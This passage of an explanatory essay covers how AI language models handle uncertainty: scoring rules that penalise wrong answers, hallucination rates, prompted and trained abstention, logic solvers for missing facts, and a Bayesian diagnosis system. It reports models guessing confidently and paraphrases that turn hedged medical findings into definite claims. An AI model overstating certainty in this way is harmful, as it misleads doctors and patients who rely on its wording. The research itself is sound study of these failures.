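The result is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 70% likely to be right would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.2, so it should answer.

Most tests charge nothing for wrong answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know". The effect is easy to see in two OpenAI models that they tested on 4,326 short factual questions:

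| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that counts correct answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% correct and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the table therefore came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

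Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built one for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

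The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. In October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A month earlier, on an older version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A low rate is no proof of knowledge, since a model that always abstained would score 0%. Nor does the rate capture all guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and drops out of the calculation. It is best to read it together with accuracy. The published scores are enough to work out the missing figures for two leading models in October, give or take a point or two:

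| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Claude answered more questions correctly and would score higher if wrong answers carried no penalty. Gemini scores higher when a wrong answer loses 1 point, and much higher when it loses 3, so neither model ranks first for every use. The last row is only an illustration, because a model told about the larger penalty might abstain more.

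### Two answers from one model

One way to estimate a model's confidence with little computation is to ask it a question twice and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore have discouraged OpenAI from using the method.

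About a third of the wrong answers survived the check. If the errors in the two attempts had been independent, they would seldom have matched, since any birthday has 364 wrong dates. But both attempts come from the same parameters, so a mistake the model learned in training is likely to appear in both. MYCIN's formula would have had the same problem with the three Chernobyl reports. Agreement between two answers from one model is some evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who haven't spoken to each other.

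### When the prompt states the price

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the scoring rule, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in exams. This addresses a weakness of MYCIN, which used the same threshold of 0.2 for harmless and dangerous conclusions. A user could tell a model to answer only if it is at least 50% confident for a pub quiz, or 99% for a question about an allergy.

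The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that abstained on every question, because too few of the answers they gave were right.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked more closely in November at why stated rules fail, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

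| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when the rule was stricter. Sometimes a model declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. This happened on 13.5% of the questions on average and on 40% for the worst version.

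A flat abstention rate of about 92% would be correct if the models were less than 50% sure of nearly everything. Moon checked this by asking each model, in a new conversation, whether its own answer was right. Moon turned the token probabilities of the reply into a confidence number, adjusted to match accuracy on questions with known answers, and ordinary software then applied the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, whereas with the "I abstain" line they had answered only 7%. So the models had usable information about their own answers, but their decisions about whether to abstain did not reflect it.

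The models may have failed to follow the rule only because they couldn't estimate their confidence while answering. Moon tested this by putting the number in the prompt, for example "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". Given that prompt, a model that follows the rule should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.04. Among some larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only about 3 points.

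The models in Kumaran and colleagues' fourth phase were larger and abstained more at higher thresholds, but they didn't follow the thresholds accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced hardly any abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the most effective one.

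MYCIN always applied its threshold of 0.2 exactly because the comparison was written in code. A threshold in a prompt can change with the stakes, but the model may not apply it. Moon's software threshold can change with the stakes and is always applied, but it depends on how the confidence numbers are adjusted. When Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the models answered too often at the 75% threshold and did worse than if they had always abstained.

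### Training a model to give up

If prompts don't work well enough, training might. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value *c* between them for giving up safely. This is Kalai's scoring rule with the reward for abstaining raised from 0 to *c*.

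The obvious method, training the model to maximise this reward, often fails. In a maze where an agent could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square, every value of *c* from 0.3 upwards led to an agent that always retreated. Giving up is easy and pays every time, so the agent soon does almost nothing else. It then so rarely reaches the goal that training has hardly any successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues maximise a different quantity:

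(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so an agent that almost never succeeds is under strong pressure to try again.

They used this to train small language models on mathematics problems, and each prompt said how cautious to be. The instruction for *c* = 0 was to "always attempt an answer", and for *c* = 0.8 it was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

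That is a large improvement for anyone who has to check the answers, but the model still earned less reward than it would have by always giving up. It had erred on 79.1% of the problems before the loss of 3.1 points, so it had solved at most 20.9% then and at most 17.8% afterwards. With *c* = 0.8, its average reward was therefore at most 0.76, compared with 0.8 for always giving up. At most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, but answering earns more than giving up only if more than 80% of the answers are right.

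The instructions were also in words, with only five levels, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to follow a numerical threshold. Moon tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of the questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. Even then, adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

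Arora and colleagues compared their method with one that trains stated confidence instead. In that second method, the model scores 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. Under this rule, the model's expected score is highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. Software then withholds answers below a chosen confidence threshold. Directly training the decision whether to answer gave more correct answers and fewer errors. However, stated confidence lets different users apply different thresholds to the same answer, an advantage this comparison leaves out.

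### From "may" to "is"

A confidence number doesn't help a doctor who never sees it. Models often summarise or rephrase text written by people and other models, and they can lose its expressions of doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed. A small open model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the report and presented the disease as the cause.

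Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether each new version sounded more certain or less certain than the original. Depending on the model and the task, certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the rewrites. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The effect was strongest when models rewrote a scientific finding as newspaper copy, where some of the increase may come from imitating journalists, but it also occurred in plain paraphrases.

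People don't agree well on how certain a sentence sounds, and the judging model's judgments matched their average opinion only moderately. Some of the apparent changes are probably noise, but noise alone would not explain why increases outnumber decreases. The problem looked much smaller on whole radiology reports, where 2% to 5% of sentences changed, though Belem and colleagues had not checked that measurement against human readers.

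When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty in 20% of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output four more times, that rose to 40%. Telling models to keep the original certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced changes in certainty in the newspaper task from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias but still left many sentences wrong.

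MYCIN's numbers, by contrast, fell with each step. A chain of five rules, each with a factor of 0.8, turned a certain fact into a conclusion with a factor of 0.33. The comparison is not exact, because each of MYCIN's rules drew a new and less secure conclusion, whereas a paraphrase is supposed to repeat the old one. But a program can copy 0.4 from one record to another without changing it, while five rounds of summarising could turn "may have had a rash as a child, according to a parent" in Ana's record into "allergic to penicillin" by the time the doctor reads it. Belem and colleagues tested verbal hedges, not numbers, so it is still unclear whether "40% confident" would survive rewriting better than "may".

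### Confidence over many steps

Most of these experiments involve a single question, but agents work through long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and is 95% likely to get each one right. If the errors are independent, it gets every step right only 36% of the time. If the errors all have one cause, such as a misread record at the start, it does so 95% of the time. If no two errors occur in the same run, it never does. The 20 confidence numbers are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to calculate how likely the whole task is to be right. Heckerman's criticism of MYCIN's formula applies here too, because an agent's steps nearly always depend on earlier ones.

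Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence also guides a model's decisions during long reasoning, such as when to check a step or abandon an approach. Arora and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result from training a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the attempt. Their method reduced errors and raised the success rate. It needs no confidence number for each step because the reward depends only on how the game ends.

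### One number for two kinds of doubt

Like a certainty factor of zero in MYCIN, a language model's 50% can mean either that the model has no information about the patient or that two of its sources contradict each other.

MYCIN's record of the rules it had applied could at least reveal a conflict, but a model's confidence number comes with no such record. But one can check a model's confidence by counting how many of its answers are right, and lower it if it is too high. Nobody could do that with a certainty factor, because it was not a probability of being right.

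The model may hold more information than its token confidence or stated confidence conveys. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both from Gemma's internal state just before it answered, and neither added anything to what that state already contained. They did not test whether the state distinguishes missing from conflicting information.

Researchers could test this by training a model on documents about invented people, half of them born in one town and half in another. For some people, the documents would never mention a birthplace. For others, half of the documents would name one town and half the other. A calibrated model should be 50% confident about both groups. Researchers would then check whether a classifier that reads the model's internal state can tell the groups apart, including for people the classifier was not trained on. If it can, the model represents a difference that is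 lost in the confidence number, as it was in MYCIN's combined factor, and a second number or an interval could restore it. If it can't, asking the model to report its confidence in more detail won't help, and the doctor will have to go back to the sources.

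## Should the reasoning about missing facts be done by the model or by separate software?

In Moon's experiments, a confidence threshold worked better when ordinary software applied it than when the model did. Builders could divide the work the same way for missing facts. A model would translate the clinic's list, rules and completeness statement into a logic program. A *solver*, software that works out what such a program implies, would then determine whether Ben's blank means "no" or "unknown".

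The argument for using separate software is that solvers apply rules exactly and language models often don't. The opposing view is that the strongest models can now apply the rules themselves, and that a solver can use only what somebody has translated into a form it can read.

### One program, four correct answers

*Not What You Meant* introduces NAF-Bench, a test of whether models can apply whichever reading of "not" the prompt names. Here is a small program of the kind it uses:

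a ← b

b ← not c

c ← not d

d ← not b

The question is whether a holds, and the correct answer depends on the reading:

| Reading of "not" | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure, as in Prolog | none | the search goes round the loop forever |
| Well-founded semantics | undefined | b holds only if it doesn't |
| Stable models, credulous | no | there is no stable model, so a holds in none |
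| Stable models, sceptical | yes | with no stable models, there is none in which a fails |

The researchers generated 120 larger programs and used solvers to certify the answer under each reading. In 30 of the programs, all four readings give "yes". The other 90 contain loops on which the readings disagree. Each model saw every program five times, once with each reading named and once with none. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt named a reading:

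| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

The last three models, which have open weights, scored lower than they could have without reading the programs. Answering "yes" to every question about stable models and "cannot be determined" to all the others would score 75% in every column, and none of the three reached 75% in any column. Some of their correct answers were also accidental. On the 30 programs that have no stable model, Qwen gave the correct sceptical answer 23 times but the correct credulous answer only 3 times, and only one of its explanations for the 23 sceptical answers mentioned that there was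 no stable model.

Shuffling the rules does not change the correct answers, but it changed the three open models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases. It changed o4-mini's answers in 15% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5's in 1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 0%.

o4-mini's mistakes under the well-founded semantics had a familiar form. It typically worked out that a statement was undefined, then treated it as false in the next step. SQL does the same in NOT EXISTS queries. DeepSeek's low score has a different cause, at least in part. On programs where the correct answer was "undefined", about 80% of its explanations reached that conclusion, but only 26% ended with the matching option.

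These three open models are also old. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, scored between 78% and 100%, depending on the reading, on a harder set of programs that the researchers released with a public leaderboard.

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all 120 programs. They answered "yes" if the loop had at least one consistent solution and the statement was true in all of them, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. None of the four readings produces this pattern, but it is sensible for Dev, who is certainly allergic to "penicillin or ibuprofen" but not certainly to penicillin. Under a rulebook written for the well-founded semantics, the correct answer for both statements would be "undefined", so someone has to tell the model which reading applies.

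But the benchmark mainly tests loops in rules, and most gaps in a clinic's records involve no loop. ClosureBench tests gaps without loops directly, but not with these two models.

### What a solver adds

The researchers also tried three ways of improving the open models, using 44 programs and the well-founded semantics. In one, the model only translated the text into a logic program, and a solver worked out the answer. In another, the model had to write down the value of every statement before answering. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage correct among usable responses, and the figure in brackets is the percentage correct when unusable responses are counted as wrong.

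| Model | Direct answer | Every value written down first | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 (59) | 82 (82) | 95 (95) |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 (48) | 62 (48) | 74 (70) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62 (45) | 69 (57) | 89 (77) |

The solver helped all three models more than writing down the values did. Writing down the values gave Llama no real gain because Llama then produced more unusable responses.

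The third method was to fine-tune small models on worked solutions that a solver had certified. This raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 41% to 91% and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 59% to 93%. But when the problems were reworded in a style Gemma had not seen in training, it solved 28 of the 44, two fewer than before the training. It had learned to handle only one style of problem, so it would be little use to a clinic whose rules are written by many people.

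Translation can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. Of Llama's 44 translations, 42 ran, but 11 of those gave the wrong answer, with no error message to distinguish it from a correct one. Few hospital protocols are as easy to translate as this text, in which each sentence corresponded to one rule. The prompt also explained how to write phrases such as "if and only if".

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors for a solver to correct, but the researchers tested them on programs of only one size and asked about one statement at a time. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, including o4-mini, in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* The models did fairly well at deciding whether a statement followed from a program and at checking a proposed stable model, but they struggled with the harder task of finding one. They also did worse on real programs than on generated ones.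 This is a reason to test current models on harder tasks, but it doesn't show that they would fail, because the 14 models are more than a year old.

*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gives another reason to use a solver. Suppose A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's is false, and C says that A's is false and B's is true. Following the references from one speaker to the next never settles anything, but trying all eight combinations of true and false shows that only one is consistent, with A and B right and C wrong. Four open models called such puzzles contradictory 31 percentage points more often than they did matching puzzles with the same answer but no loop.

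Bae then restated the circular puzzles as plain logical constraints that did not mention truth. False reports of contradiction fell by 36 points, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 32% to 18%. Bae suggests passing the constraints to a solver, which can handle them easily even when the translation makes the puzzle harder for the model.

A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers has a strong case for using a solver. The case is weaker for the best models, but there still is one. In the test with shuffled rules, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 99.7% of 640 prompts correctly, which leaves about two mistakes. A working solver would have made none, and someone could inspect the program it ran.

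### A logic that gets its facts from a model

A solver normally works only with the facts it receives. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a formal logic for the reasoning but query a language model whenever the reasoning requires the truth value of a basic statement, such as "Valium is addictive".

The software prompts the model separately on whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The answers determine which of Belnap's four values the statement gets: "true" if the model can only verify it, "false" if it can only refute it, "both" (conflicting evidence) if it can do both, and "neither" (lack of evidence) if it can do neither.

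If the prompt included the clinic's notes, a model that performed well would answer "yes" to both questions about Ana's penicillin allergy and "no" to both about Ben's.

The software stores each pair of answers so a statement can't change its value halfway through a proof. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete, meaning it derives only conclusions that follow from the premises and can derive all of them. Their proof is short because the logic already allows any assignment of values to basic statements, wherever the values come from. The guarantee therefore covers the steps of the reasoning but not the model's answers. If the model wrongly verifies that a drug is safe, the logic will derive whatever follows from that.

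Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 800 proposed answers, half of them wrong, to factual questions. When the models were asked the two questions, the software accepted only a verdict of "true" or "false" and otherwise abstained. This raised macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, by about 6 points compared with asking a single true-or-false question. But the models reached a verdict on only 50% to 59% of the answers.

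Almost any method that can skip difficult items will beat one that has to judge them all. A fairer test would have compared the method with a confidence threshold that skipped the same number of items. Still, the method seems to have chosen well which items to skip. On one of the two question sets, the three larger models scored 65.7% on all items with the single question. With two questions, they judged only 58.4% of the items and scored 73.6% on those. If these scores are percentages correct and both methods gave the same verdicts on the judged items, the models were right on only about 55% of the skipped items with the single question, hardly better than guessing.

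It is less clear that "both" means conflicting evidence. On the same question set, the GPT models returned "both" for 59% of items and "neither" for 0.1%, while the Claude models returned "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%, so the difference must come largely from the models. A model that tends to go along with its prompt will verify a claim when asked to verify it and refute it when asked to refute it, which produces "both" even if the evidence doesn't conflict. A doctor who read "both" as a sign that medical sources disagree could be misled.

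In a second experiment, Allen and colleagues gave their software 200 facts and 28 rules about drugs, some deliberately wrong. One stated that benzodiazepines, the family that includes Valium, are not addictive. The software derived 712 further statements and checked them with GPT-4o. It found 92 contradictions between the rules and the model, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a rule had classed as non-addictive. As under Belnap's rules, the contradictions did not spread to unrelated conclusions. The software also found two gaps, including whether aspirin is safe for the heart, which depends on the patient.

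The researchers had planted the errors, so the count of 92 does not show how many mistakes the method would find in a real collection of rules, or how many false alarms it would raise. The software also passes statements to the model nearly as written, so if a hospital refers to a drug by an internal code, the model will probably answer "neither", meaning that it can neither verify nor refute the claim, even if it can recognize the drug by its usual name.

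### Leaving the diagnosis to probabilities

A diagnosis usually rests on degrees of evidence, which call for probabilities. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, built a system in which the language model only talks to the patient. It phrases the questions and turns the replies into entries such as "fever: yes, uncertain". Separate software keeps a probability for each disease and runs the interview:

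1. It chooses the question whose answer should, on average, reduce its uncertainty about the disease the most.
2. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, giving hedged replies less weight.
3. It names a disease once its probability passes a threshold. If no disease has done so by the time the questions run out, it abstains.

For a reply with confidence *c*, the software replaces the usual likelihood with

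*c* × P(reply | disease) + (1 − *c*)

Suppose fever occurs in 80% of patients with one disease and 20% of patients with another. A definite "yes" about fever has a *c* of 1 and multiplies the odds in favour of the first disease by 4. "I think so" has a *c* of 0.5 and multiplies them by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. At a *c* of 0 the odds would not change, so a missing answer counts neither for nor against a disease, as with UNKNOWN in MYCIN.

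The prompt that processes the patient's opening description also tells the model not to infer a "no" when the description doesn't mention something. But Kesmen and colleagues calculated the software's table of probabilities from about a million synthetic patient records, and with a few exceptions they counted a finding as absent if a record didn't mention it. A hospital that calculated the table this way from its own incomplete records would build a closed-world assumption into every diagnosis.

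The system did well on simulated patients. In a test with 100 patients and 49 possible diseases, the system with GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, named the right disease for 82% of patients. The best of the other systems using the same model got 60%. In a test with 50 patients, the system scored 78%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 60% working alone.

The comparison is lopsided, because the probabilities came from the same dataset as the patients, and the models working alone had no such table. Kesmen and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the larger model of each family supplied the probabilities. These are the percentages of patients with the right diagnosis:

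| Family | Large model alone | Small model alone | Small model with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 52 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70 | 62 | 64 |

Most of the advantage over the large models came from the table. This test even favoured the software, which assumes that symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease, an assumption Heckerman called "idiot Bayes". The simulated patients fitted it perfectly, because a separate random draw decided each symptom. Kesmen and colleagues attribute their gains to separating language from reasoning. The table supports the narrower claim that the software let GPT-5.4-nano nearly match a much more expensive model while using that model's knowledge.

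The threshold has a clearer benefit. With a small Gemini model, raising it from 0.2 to 0.95 increased the share of diagnoses that were correct from 77% to 97%, but only 58% of patients got a diagnosis, down from 96%. A clinic can choose between these settings, and the software will apply the chosen one every time. But the probabilities aren't always accurate. With GPT-5.4-nano, only 88% of the diagnoses above the 0.95 threshold were right, although that figure comes from just 32 patients.

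Errors in language also affect the diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses across six versions of the system. In 41 of them, the software had received at least three findings that the patient did not have. Some of these false findings came from the model that played the patient, so real patients might produce fewer. But the software cannot recognise a false finding, so it updates on it just as it would on a true one.

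### What nobody has written down

Separate software also lacks the background knowledge that a reader brings to the records. If Ana's entry says "amoxicillin" and nobody has stored the rule that links it to penicillin, a solver using the closed-world assumption will conclude that she can have penicillin. A capable model would probably notice the problem. As a compromise, the model could propose missing rules for a pharmacist to approve. The pharmacist would then check each rule once instead of every answer that depends on it. This helps only with the rules that the model proposes.

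MoBayes has a similar limit because it can diagnose only the diseases on its list. Kesmen and colleagues regard abstention as a safety valve, but the software may not abstain when a patient has an unlisted disease. The probabilities of the listed diseases always add up to 1, so a listed disease that resembles the patient's can still pass the threshold. During the interview, the software also can't use information that doesn't answer its question. If a patient who is asked about a cough mentions a recent trip to the tropics, the software will ignore the trip, though a doctor would find it useful to know.

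Some questions have no records or rules to translate. A solver cannot find Adam Kalai's birthday unless somebody supplies a source that contains it. The method of Allen and colleagues uses the model's own knowledge in a formal proof, but it can only assess a statement it is given, such as "Kalai was born on 3 March", and cannot suggest a date itself.

A solver can apply a statement that a list is complete, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is true of a source such as a "highlights digest", and the models in CROWN-QA were poor at that. If a model wrongly declares the digest complete, the solver will give a definite "no" when asked about facts the digest left out.

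### An experiment that could settle it

NAF-Bench compares weaker models with and without a solver, but tests the strongest models only without one. To choose between the two arrangements, researchers would need to give the strongest models real rulebooks, such as hospital protocols or the regulations for a welfare benefit, and have experts agree on the answers in advance. Each model would answer every question twice, once directly and once by translating the text for a solver. The cases should range from a few rules to several hundred, and each should come with different statements about which records are complete.

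The researchers would then have to sort the errors by cause. If most come from misapplying the rules as cases get longer, a solver is worth using. If most come from misreading the text, the translations will contain the same misreadings, and the main benefit of a solver is that a person can inspect the program. If the answers often depend on rules that nobody wrote down, the model's direct answers should be more accurate. The researchers would also need to count how many wrong answers came with a warning, because a clinic can deal with a translation that fails to run much more easily than with one that runs and gives a wrong answer.

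A clinic could use both arrangements without waiting for this experiment. If the direct answer and the solver's answer differ, at least one is wrong, and a person can check the record. If they agree, that is some evidence that they are right, but both could still be wrong, just as a model can give the same wrong answer twice.
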